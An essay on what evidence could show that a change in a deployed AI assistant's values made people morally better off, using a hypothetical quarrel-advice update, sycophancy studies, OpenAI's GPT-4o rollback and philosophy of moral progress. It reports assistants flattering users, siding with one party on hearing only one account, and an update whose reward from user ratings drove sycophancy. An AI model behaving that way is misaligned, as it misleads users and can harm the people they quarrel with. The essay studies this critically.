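# What population-level evidence could show that a deployed AI value change was a moral improvement

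## What it takes to show that a value change did good

People mostly ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini practical questions, but they also ask some that are moral or close to it, like whether to lend money to a brother again or whether a friend deserves an apology. In its answers, an assistant tends to endorse some conduct, discourage other conduct, refuse certain requests and affirm certain feelings. People call this pattern the system's values, though the term need not imply that the system has convictions of its own. A value change is a shift in this pattern, whether or not the developer intended it. A system's moral influence is its effect on how people judge moral matters or treat one another.

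For example, a developer might update its assistant to be less ready to tell users that they were right in a quarrel. A woman writes that her sister backed out of hosting their mother for the holidays, that she shouted at her sister on the phone, and that they have not spoken for a week. She asks whether she was wrong to shout. The old version replies that her anger makes perfect sense and that her sister let everyone down. The new version points out that it has heard only one side, asks what the sister might say about the cancellation, and suggests that the shouting may have been a mistake even if the complaint was fair. The developer hopes that such quarrels will now end sooner and more fairly, but it is surprisingly hard to find out whether they do.

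### How developers change a system's values

Large developers write down how they want their systems to behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. Editing the document has no effect on a model until the change is trained into it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's training process. OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal responses, then has it answer many prompts. Reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour, so a developer can change a system's values by giving a little more weight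 to what users like, without editing the written standard.

A quicker route is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, because this requires no retraining.

The closest real case to the quarrel update appears in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic looked for sycophancy, meaning unwarranted agreement or flattery. An automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Often Claude had agreed outright that the absent party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Anthropic studied how users push back when they dislike an answer and built artificial relationship scenarios around those patterns. The model wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of it graded them against the constitution.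 In relationship guidance, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor.

A change in an AI model's character can reach users and be reversed in less than a week. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday night it was changing the system prompt to reduce the update's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours.

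### The four claims

Anyone who says that the quarrel update did good is making four claims:

1. The model's behaviour changed. The new version tells users that they were right less often than the old one did.
2. People changed. They judge or handle their quarrels differently from before.
3. The update caused the change in people.
4. The change in people was morally better.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

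Anthropic has good evidence for a claim of the first kind. Its researchers took real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user, had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own, and graded the continuations. This test is demanding because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said, but it measures only the model's behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

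A clear change in a model can come with little or no visible change in the conduct one cares about. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with an AI system every other day for three weeks. One version affirmed whatever the user thought, while the other stayed neutral and offered several perspectives. Participants noticed the difference and felt more understood by the affirming version, but the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in intellectual humility or in time spent with others. A separate experiment with 1,099 people measured blame, which the quarrel update ought to change. People who discussed a conflict once with the affirming version blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral version. The evidence is mixed, since the paper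 also cites earlier work in which one sycophantic conversation left people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict.

Even if people's behaviour changes after an update, the update may not be the cause. Suppose that before the update, 30% of users who had described a quarrel to the assistant reported a month later that they had apologised, and that after it, 36% did. If the figure also rose from 30% to 36% among people who never use the assistant, something else may explain the rise, perhaps that the second survey fell just after the holidays. Researchers need to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the update. They can't observe it directly, so they have to estimate it from a comparison.

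The comparison can also mislead if the update changes who uses the product. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI system, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. If the users who most want to hear that they were right switch to a rival product after the quarrel update, the remaining users will apologise more on average than the original group did, even if none of them has changed.

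Random assignment deals with most of this. The researcher randomly assigns people to the new version or the old one. Because assignment doesn't depend on temperament, season or how much someone likes flattery, the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and the group on the old version can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other group without the change. The researcher has to follow up everyone, including those who leave. A developer can do this inside a live product by keeping a randomly chosen holdback group on the old version.

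Even then, a trial that compared two whole releases could show that the new release changed people, but not which of its changes was responsible. Anthropic does not credit the fall in sycophancy to the new training data alone because, it notes, many things change between one generation of a model and the next.

Random assignment cannot settle the fourth claim. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two language models. One argued from deontological principles, on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better result. The other argued from utilitarian principles, on which overall well-being decides. Each group moved towards its model's principles, and more than half of the difference between the groups remained two weeks later. This is strong evidence that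 the models changed people's views, but it does not show which group ended up with better ones. A utilitarian will think the second group improved, a deontologist will prefer the first, and someone who mainly wants people to reach their own moral views may be unhappy about both.

The quarrel update has the same difficulty. Suppose a good trial shows that the update caused the rise in apologies. Some of the extra apologies come from people who had behaved unfairly and now admit it. Others may come from people who apologise to a partner who bullies them, because the assistant encouraged them to think about the partner's side. A count of apologies includes both kinds. Calling the total an improvement requires a criterion of improvement fixed before anyone sees the data. Theories of moral progress differ, so someone has to choose the criterion and defend the choice.

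### Reading a measured difference

An outcome measure is whatever researchers record about people or societies to judge the effect of a change. For the quarrel update, it might be whether the two sisters are speaking again after a month, or whether each thinks the other treated her fairly. Such measures take a lot of work to collect, so researchers often settle for a proxy, something easier to measure that they use in place of what they care about. Apologies are a proxy for fair reconciliation. OpenAI calls its pre-release tests a proxy for how useful a model is to its users. A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with the real thing. An update can change that, for example by leading people to apologize when they don't owe an apology.

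Once there are two groups and an outcome, the next matter is how far apart the groups are. Raw differences are hard to compare across studies that use different scales, so researchers often report Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. In the three-week study, people who had talked with the affirming AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on average on a 7-point scale, 0.19 points below the neutral group's 5.70. Ibrahim and colleagues report *d* = 0.20, which implies a standard deviation of a little under one point. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the affirming group about 56% of the time, compared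 with 50% if there were no effect.

Right after the conversations, Lyu and colleagues found differences of 0.90 and 0.98 on their two moral scales. With differences of that size, the same draw would favour the expected group about 75 times in 100. Those are large effects, but the participants were judging the same dilemmas they had just discussed with the model. An effect on how someone treats a sister a month later would probably be much smaller.

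Any such number comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The three-week study had 1,364 participants in four groups. If the groups were equal in size, the interval around the satisfaction effect runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.35. The effect is statistically significant because this interval excludes zero. For intellectual humility, the measured effect was 0.01, and the same calculation gives an interval from about −0.14 to 0.16. The study can therefore rule out a large effect on humility, but not an effect of 0.10 in either direction, which would be worth knowing about if the AI had enough users.

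### What a population adds

AI has enough users for a population-level study. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to a September 2026 OpenAI announcement reported in the Serbian news article *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026). How many of them want advice about how to live is less certain, and the estimate depends on whether one counts conversations or people. Anthropic found that about 6% of conversations sought personal guidance and that 12% of those concerned relationships, which makes roughly seven conversations in every thousand. The share of people is much higher. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* summarises a May 2026 survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet had social or emotional interactions with AI. Of that group, 53% agreed that they turn to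 it for advice on difficult situations with other people, which is about one online adult in seven. Pew Research Center (2026) asked more narrowly about emotional support and found that one American adult in ten used AI for it.

At this scale, effects too small to notice in any one conversation can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that ten million people a week ask an assistant about a quarrel, and that the update raises the share who apologise from 30% to 31%. That would mean 100,000 more apologies a week. No one would notice the change by reading transcripts, and a trial with a few hundred people in each group would be too small to detect it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that small shifts in moral inclination could add up in the same way and change public attitudes to questions such as how to ration healthcare. This is a conjecture, since their experiments measured individuals,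 but the arithmetic is sound.

Rare and severe harms raise the opposite problem, because an average can improve while a few people are seriously harmed. A Washington Post article that Newsday carried in September 2026 describes lawsuits by the families of people who developed delusions, or harmed themselves or others, after long exchanges with chatbots. OpenAI and Google deny responsibility. With the quarrel update, the worry is that someone might go back to a violent partner after the assistant urged them to consider the partner's point of view. If this happened to one user in a million, another invented number, it would affect 1,200 people among 1.2 billion users. A trial the size of the three-week study would almost certainly include none of them, and finding no cases among 1,364 participants would only exclude, with 95% confidence, rates above about one in 450.

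The sister never opened the app or gave a rating, and she appears in the transcript only through the user's side of the quarrel. What happens to her is a third-party outcome, and it may be the most important outcome for an update about quarrels. Tests of the model and surveys of its users both leave her out, so someone has to ask her whether she got a fairer hearing.

Shared norms are even harder to observe. If millions of people get used to an adviser that asks about the other side, they may start to ask each other the same thing, or to think less of a friend who simply agrees with them. AI could just as easily have the opposite influence. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that effortless affirmation from AI raises the standard by which people judge their human relationships. Either norm would spread to people who have never used the assistant, and to users whom a researcher had kept on the old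 version. This is interference, where one person's exposure affects another person's outcome. A comparison between users of the old and new versions could then show no difference because both groups had changed.

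## Stating in advance what would count as moral improvement

Even if researchers learned exactly how the quarrel update affected users, the people they quarrelled with and everyone else, they would have a list of differences, such as more apologies, shorter silences between siblings and fewer calls to friends for advice. They could not call any of these better or worse without also taking a view on how people ought to treat one another.

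David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals slide from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, split any claim of moral improvement along the same line. One part is descriptive (a change occurred) and the other is normative (the new state of affairs is morally better, other things being equal). For the quarrel update, the argument might run:

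1. The update led users to apologise more often.
2. It is morally better when people apologise more often.
3. So the update was, in this respect, a moral improvement.

A bigger trial makes the first line more certain but doesn't support the second, which is false for apologies to a bullying partner. Counting only apologies from people who were in the wrong could fix this, but that requires a definition of being in the wrong, which is another moral premise.

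In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2012) argues that people grow up with a mixture of factual and ethical beliefs, so Hume's puzzle is wrong to picture them deriving a morality from bare facts. The real question, he thinks, is how a group should revise that mixture when it learns something new. This makes the task less hopeless, since a developer can start from commitments that most people already share. The conclusion still depends on an ethical premise, though, and someone who doesn't share it can accept all the data and reject the conclusion.

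### Why the premise has to come first

Almost any result of a quarrel trial can be described as a moral improvement. If apologies go up, people may be taking responsibility, and if they go down, people may have stopped apologising for things that weren't their fault. Longer quarrels can show deeper reflection, and shorter ones can show that people make up faster. Any of these descriptions might be true, but if a developer chooses one after seeing the result, the trial hasn't tested whether the change was an improvement.

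If researchers measure many outcomes, an update that has no effect can look like an improvement by chance. Suppose they measure 20 unrelated outcomes and call a difference significant if luck alone would produce one that large, in either direction, 5% of the time. The probability that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The probability that at least one looks significant in the direction the developer prefers is about 40%.

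Medical researchers deal with this by registering a trial, which means publishing a dated statement of what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they have the results. People registering a moral criterion must also state which direction counts as better, for whom, and what losses elsewhere would cancel the gain. Registration lets readers see that nobody picked the premise to suit the data, though the premise may still be bad. Choosing the criterion before the release also helps, because by the time results arrive, the people choosing may have spent months using the new version, which could affect their judgment.

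### Problems solved

In *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher argues that human ancestors cared about one another enough to live in small groups but not enough to do it easily, so they worked out rules to make up for their limited sympathy. He calls a failure to respond to what other people want or need an altruism failure. He sees morality as a social technology for remedying these failures, and thinks a society makes moral progress when it overcomes one. Kitcher describes this as progress *from* a problem rather than progress *to* a goal. For example, people can see that two sisters who no longer speak have a problem without knowing what a perfect family would look like.

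On Kitcher's account, a situation counts as a problem only if it interferes with the aims of almost anyone placed in it, whatever their particular desires. He also says that responsiveness varies in three ways: how much weight a person gives to someone else's wishes, whose wishes get that weight, and in what circumstances. Researchers could in principle observe all three by finding out whether the woman in the quarrel now gives her sister's reasons more weight, whether she does the same for a colleague, and whether she does it when she hasn't just used the app.

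A fall in conflict is weaker evidence of moral improvement than it looks, because a ruling elite can also reduce conflict by punishing anyone who makes trouble, as Buchanan (2012) points out in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*. Kitcher does not count that as progress, because it reduces conflict without fixing the lack of responsiveness that causes it. Buchanan replies that a commitment to acknowledging everyone's wishes, even where repression would keep the peace more easily, already looks like a moral commitment. Kitcher denies that his account assumes one. Whoever is right about the origins of morality, a researcher who uses this criterion has to check whether the quieter person's wishes are now taken into account, as well as whether there are fewer quarrels.

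The quieter person may not see a problem. The Center for Ethics and Philosophy in Practice in Munich, introducing Kitcher's lectures, notes that he has to explain how a problem can exist when few people recognise it, and how people can generally agree that there is a problem and be mistaken. Some remedies also make another problem worse. Kitcher denies that any expert can decide how much weight each problem gets in those cases, and he leaves that to a collective decision. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes the procedure he proposes, a conversation that includes the perspective of everyone affected, which for the quarrel update would have to include the sister's.

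### A change that came about in the right way

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson worries that people who judge a change in norms will simply apply the norms they prefer. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes judging the process that led to the change instead. If a society changed its norms by learning something, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She says a society can learn by reducing bias or through experiments in living, an idea she shares with John Stuart Mill. In such an experiment, people try out a new arrangement and find out what it is like to live under it.

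Researchers can ask what prompted the update, whose complaints the developer heard, and whether the people affected could object to it and get it changed. Anthropic's retraining of Claude on relationship advice does fairly well on bias, since Anthropic intended it to correct one-sided judgements, but less well on participation, because the training Anthropic describes gave no role to people on the other side of real quarrels.

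A good process can still produce a bad norm, and the reverse can happen too. Buchanan and Powell give the example of the emperor Caracalla, who in 212 extended Roman citizenship to free adult men throughout the empire. Some historians suspect that he wanted taxes and soldiers, but the new citizens were still better off, at least if equal status matters. The process test also needs a premise about what matters, because calling a judgement biased implies that it left out something that deserved weight. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson describes her perspective on what people owe each other as broadly contractualist. Contractualists hold, roughly, that moral rules must be ones people could justify to one another. Contractualism is an attractive starting point, but someone who thinks that morality consists of divine commands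 won't accept it.

### Wider concern

Many familiar examples of moral progress involve people extending concern to those they had ignored, such as foreigners, slaves or animals. Buchanan and Powell concentrate on this kind of change and think it may be the most important. A researcher could look for it by checking whose interests people mention when they explain a decision, or whom they will make sacrifices to help.

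But Buchanan and Powell do not treat wider concern as good in itself. People who credit rivers or sacred objects with interests extend concern by mistake, and this sometimes harms other people. Concern for everyone can also weaken people's obligations to those close to them. Widening concern is only one of the ten types of progress they list, which also include better moral reasoning, better motivation, and ceasing to condemn things that were never wrong, such as interracial marriage. The quarrel update fits some of these better than it fits widening, because the woman who shouted at her sister already believed that her sister mattered but lacked her sister's side of the story.

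Buchanan and Powell also ask what produced an improvement. Homicide in Europe has fallen about fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. If the cause was at first only that stronger states and growing markets gave people more to lose from violence, the early decline was good but didn't involve people's moral capacities. Buchanan and Powell reserve "moral progress in the robust sense" for changes that do involve those capacities. If a user sends her sister an apology that the assistant wrote, and never thinks about what she did, the sister may be better off even though no progress of that kind has occurred. A developer should say in advance whether it means to claim only an improvement or also moral progress in the robust sense.

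### Better lives

A simpler criterion is welfare, under which a change is better if people's lives go better. This covers what the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) calls wide moral progress, which means morally relevant gains that don't obviously come from a change in moral attitudes, such as lower child mortality. The welfare criterion automatically includes the sister, and researchers can use existing surveys and health records, though they have to choose which ones separately.

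People disagree about whether a good life consists of feeling good, getting what one wants, or having things such as health and friendship even if one doesn't want them. The affirming AI in the three-week study left people feeling more understood but less satisfied with their real-world interactions, so whether it raised their welfare depends on how much each of those effects counts. Total welfare also doesn't show who is harmed. It could rise even if the update sent someone back to a violent partner, and many people would refuse to call that an improvement.

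### Asking people who know both

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both would choose, leaving aside any sense of duty to choose it. Researchers could stretch this test to cover ways of handling a quarrel by having people use each version of the assistant for some months and then asking which they would rather have.

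The test would require people to have compared two ways of getting on with a sister. Ibrahim and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles this, but the people in it had compared only chatbots before choosing one to continue with.

Mill knew that some people who have experienced both higher and lower pleasures give up the higher for the lower. He answered that they have usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, which is easily destroyed. He may be right, but a researcher who can disqualify judges who disagree on these grounds can defend any conclusion. Researchers therefore have to specify in the registration, before anyone votes, who counts as a competent judge.

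### What the evidence showed about slavery

Almost everyone now regards the abolition of slavery as a moral improvement, and Kitcher, Anderson, and Buchanan and Powell all rely on it as an example. Evidence played a smaller part in that judgement than one might expect.

Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* says that most people in the premodern world saw slavery as they saw poverty, as undesirable but impossible to abolish. Anderson opens a lecture on British abolition, described in the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, with John Newton, a devout man who captained slave ships without moral scruples. He came to look back on this in horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade. He can't have lacked facts, since he had seen more of the trade than most of its critics. Kitcher makes a similar point about the American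 Quaker John Woolman, an early opponent of slavery. Many of Woolman's knowledgeable and pious contemporaries thought that the suffering of black people did not matter morally, so more evidence of suffering could not, by itself, have moved them.

The British campaign also began without a discovery. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown attributes its start in the late 1780s to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath.

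Ordinary measurement could address one part of the dispute, whether free workers could replace slaves on the plantations. The evidence at the time favoured the slaveholders. Guelzo, reviewing the historian Seymour Drescher's work, notes that the statistics made slave plantations look ideally suited to certain climates and crops, while early emancipation in Haiti and Sierra Leone looked discouraging. Anyone who had chosen plantation output as the criterion in advance would have had to advise against abolition.

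Other evidence could only come afterwards. In August 1834 Britain ended slavery in its West Indian colonies but bound most of the freed people to their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Reports soon followed, and Bloomsbury's guide to primary documents lists several, including a narrative by James Williams, an apprenticed labourer in Jamaica, and an 1838 survey by the Americans James Thome and Horace Kimball. In the 1840s the colonial economies faltered. *The Experiment and Its Challenges* (Gabriel, 2023) recounts that in the same years former slaves asserted their rights as workers and pressed for a wider liberty than many American abolitionists had in mind. The decade therefore counts as a disappointment if the criterion is economic performance, but as an advance if it is former slaves' ability to assert their rights.

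Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried out systems of free labour. In all three, freed people fought over the terms and ended up with more freedom than the abstract moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them. Their part in the struggle also partly corrected racist beliefs about them. Buchanan and Powell explain why such evidence arrives late. If a society bars people from education and confines them to menial work, they get little chance to show what they can do, so everyday experience seems to confirm the belief that they are incapable.

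I think the case against slavery was already sufficient in the 1780s for anyone who granted that enslaved people's suffering and wishes counted. The later evidence mattered because people learned from it what freedom should involve.

A criterion registered in advance can be wrong, and the results may reveal the mistake. A committee writing a criterion for the abolition of slavery in 1833 would probably have focused on sugar production and orderly labour, and would probably not have asked the people it was about to free. The best response is to report the verdict under the original criterion anyway, then change the criterion openly and apply the new one to new data. Asking the people affected while drafting the first version would reduce such mistakes.

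### When the change alters the judges

After a year with an assistant that keeps asking about the other side, users may value even-handedness more and find their old loyalties a bit childish. After a year with the flattering version, users may feel that a friend who asks such questions is letting them down. If researchers ask each group whether its version is good, both may say yes.

The political theorist Jon Elster described one way this can happen in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. His preference has adapted to what he can get, without his choosing or noticing the change. Elster contrasts this with learning. A preference that changed because options were lost tends to change back when they return, whereas one that came from experience tends to last. Researchers can use this difference by giving people access to the old version again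 and checking whether they still approve of the new one.

Reports of welfare can adapt to circumstances too. The economist Amartya Sen discusses a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, and Sen saw no reason to believe that the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives an opposite case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a poor, dry part of Andhra Pradesh had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their living conditions as unhealthy. After a government education programme they did, and they began demanding clean water and electricity. A satisfaction survey might have recorded the programme as a harm. Nussbaum's remedy, a list of things that every person should be able to do or be whether or not they ask for them,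 is reasonable but is also a moral premise.

Mill's test faces a deeper version of the difficulty. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people what they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her example is becoming a vampire. All the vampires say that it is wonderful, but someone who is still human can't tell whether the life is better or whether becoming a vampire just makes people like being one. Growing up with an assistant as one's main confidant might change people in this way, though getting advice about one quarrel does not.

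Researchers can do several things about this, and none of them is enough alone.

Evaluators can question users before assigning them to a version and again afterwards. Beforehand, they can ask how users would want an adviser to treat them in a quarrel, and whether they would be glad to become someone who apologises more readily. If users approve both times, adaptation is a less likely explanation for their later approval. If they object at first but approve later, they may have learned something or merely adjusted, so it helps to ask for their reasons and offer them the old version again.

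They can also ask people who have used neither version to read both sides of a quarrel and judge who behaved fairly, without telling them which version was involved. These readers haven't adapted to the assistant, but they share their society's prejudices, and they will be harder to find once nearly everyone uses such systems.

Most importantly, they can ask the people the change may have harmed. Buchanan and Powell retell Alexis de Tocqueville's story of an affectionate grandmother in pre-revolutionary France who wrote with approval that the authorities had broken a tax protester on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. Her kindness to her family was not evidence of how the villagers were doing. Similarly, users who like the new version can't say how it affected the people they quarrelled with. Those people are biased too, because they also want to win, and they may have adapted, as Sen's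 widows had. But the three groups are likely to err in different directions, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than a larger sample from any one group.

### The charge of circularity

A critic can also object that people judge moral change by standards they hold partly because of earlier changes that they now call progress. Someone who accepts same-sex relationships will see their growing acceptance as an improvement, while someone who condemns them will see it as a decline. The Blog of the APA raises the question of which moral standards people should apply, even assuming such standards exist. A developer is especially exposed to this objection. If it writes in its constitution that considering the other side is good, trains a model to encourage this, and then counts how many users do it, success is almost guaranteed by definition.

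One reply is to require agreement between rival criteria. If both sisters are happier, the one who was wronged says she got a fair hearing, and people who know both versions prefer the new one, then a critic has to reject several standards at once to deny that anything improved. Buchanan and Powell reason similarly about the fall in homicide and infectious disease, which count as improvements on a broad range of plausible moralities. The conclusion then depends much less on one person's convictions, though some circularity remains because someone still draws up the list of plausible criteria and leaves the slaveholder's off it.

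Requiring the criteria to agree is harder when they conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of quarrels end within a month under the new version, compared with 50% under the old one, and that people on both sides are a little more content on average. But when one person depends on the other for money or housing, the dependent person gives way in 70% of quarrels instead of 55%.

This is an improvement under a welfare criterion. It is doubtful under Kitcher's, because part of the new peace comes from weaker people giving up what they wanted, much as they would under Buchanan's repressive rulers. Mill's judges might prefer the quieter household, but some of them are the dependent people, who may prefer it only because they have stopped wanting what they couldn't have. Anderson would ask whether any of the dependent people had a say in the design.

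A rule that requires all the criteria to agree produces no verdict here, which in practice usually means keeping the old version. Keeping it is not neutral, because the old version also influences people. The same rule would have blocked abolition if plantation output had been one of the criteria. Weighing the results against one another would produce a verdict, but someone would have to choose the weights, which is what people disagreed about in the first place.

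So the reply works for the easier cases but fails for many where people most want an answer. A split is still informative, because in this example it shows who is losing. The developer could keep the new behaviour for quarrels between equals and change it for the rest. Until then, it should report that the update helped some people at the expense of others.

### A criterion for the quarrel update

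Here is what a developer might register before the release. The numbers are again invented.

The premise is that each person in a quarrel deserves a fair hearing, and that nobody should have to give way out of fear or dependence. People who have been in that position, including some who have left abusive partners, help write the criterion.

The main result is the share of quarrels in which both people, asked separately, say that the other listened and that the outcome was fair. The developer will claim an improvement only if this share is at least two percentage points higher under the new version, the confidence interval excludes zero, and none of the following happens:

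- Apologies rise mainly among people who had little to apologise for, in the opinion of outside readers who see both accounts but don't know which version the user had.
- People who depend on the other person for money or housing give way more often than they did under the old version.
- Users are happier with how their quarrels end, but the people they quarrelled with report less fairness.
- Users' approval of the new version depends on having lost the old one, so that it disappears when they can choose again.
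- More users return to, or stay with, a partner they fear.

Any of the first four would change the verdict to "mixed" or "worse", depending on its size, and the registration should specify the sizes. The last would count as a failure whatever else improved. A trial may be too small to detect it, so the developer also commits to keep checking for it after the release and not to describe an absence of cases as proof of safety.

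Researchers also need the other person's consent. In the conversation that Justice Everywhere reports, Kitcher welcomed using technology for social experiments on condition that all participants give informed consent. The user can agree when she signs up, but her sister has not agreed to anything, so researchers have to ask her before they question her about the quarrel. If many of the sisters refuse, the main result will be based on the quarrels in which both people were still willing to talk, which are probably the ones that went best. The developer should therefore register the lowest response rate at which it will still claim an improvement.

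## Why engagement, satisfaction and complaint rates mislead

Interviewing both people in thousands of quarrels takes months, but within days of a release a developer knows how much people use the new version, how they rate its answers and how many complain. The quarrel update would probably fail by these measures. Users told they may have been wrong to shout will give fewer thumbs-up, some will use a rival product for their next quarrel, and a few will complain that the assistant has turned cold. None of this shows that the sisters are worse off. Conversely, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had looked good on both usage and ratings.

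### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of memory (what ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations), fresher data, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

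The combined model did well on most of the usual offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts before release. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI uses such tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred this version's answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily.

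The warning came from people whose job was to talk to the model. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. They say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, no release test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it.

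OpenAI chose to trust the figures over the testers' impression. Once everyone had the update, the company's most vocal users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, partly to keep that version's gains in maths and coding. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. A developer that stops fixing a problem when complaints die down may stop too early.

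OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change helps if people tire of flattery, but someone can stay satisfied for years with an adviser who always takes her side. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests, let bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models first on volunteers, and announce even subtle updates.

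### Engagement

Engagement figures record whether people open a product, how often, and for how long. In early 2023 OpenAI hired a firm to track ChatGPT's use by hour, day, week and month, and by April 2025 the rate at which people returned had become an important measure at the company. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI tracks returns because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

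For many tasks, a sudden drop in use after a release is good evidence that something broke. A programmer who keeps getting code that doesn't run will soon go elsewhere. Advice about a quarrel is different because good advice can remove the need for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users talked to the old version five times about an average quarrel because they kept coming back angry, and talk to the new one only three times because its advice helps. Use falls by 40%. It would fall by just as much if the new version were so preachy that people gave up after three conversations.

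Total time also gives most weight to the heaviest users, who may be the people the product serves worst. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used it daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Nobody assigned people to heavy use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Even so, a developer can't treat extra hours from this group as a benefit.

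People who leave drop out of many of these figures, and people who never had an account were never in them.

Usage responds to a change in values, though it is hard to say how much. The Information reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed after the release of GPT-5, which users found colder than GPT-4o. It also reports that OpenAI's leaders credited the later recovery to updates that made ChatGPT warmer and better at workplace tasks. Google released a popular image generator during the slowdown, so competition also affected growth.

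### Ratings

A thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer when she read it, not how much she liked it or what she thought a month later, when she knew how the advice had turned out. Ratings also leave out people who don't bother to rate and the other people the answer was about.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that ratings can mislead, because it measured both the ratings and the effect of the advice in the same people. The study first tested 11 widely used models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the poster was in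 the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from that forum and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight turns with an AI that responded in one of those two ways. Everyone then answered questions on 7-point scales. The table gives the affirming AI's estimated effect in scale points, compared with the disapproving AI.

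| | Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying whether a human or an AI seemed to reply (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make repairs | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

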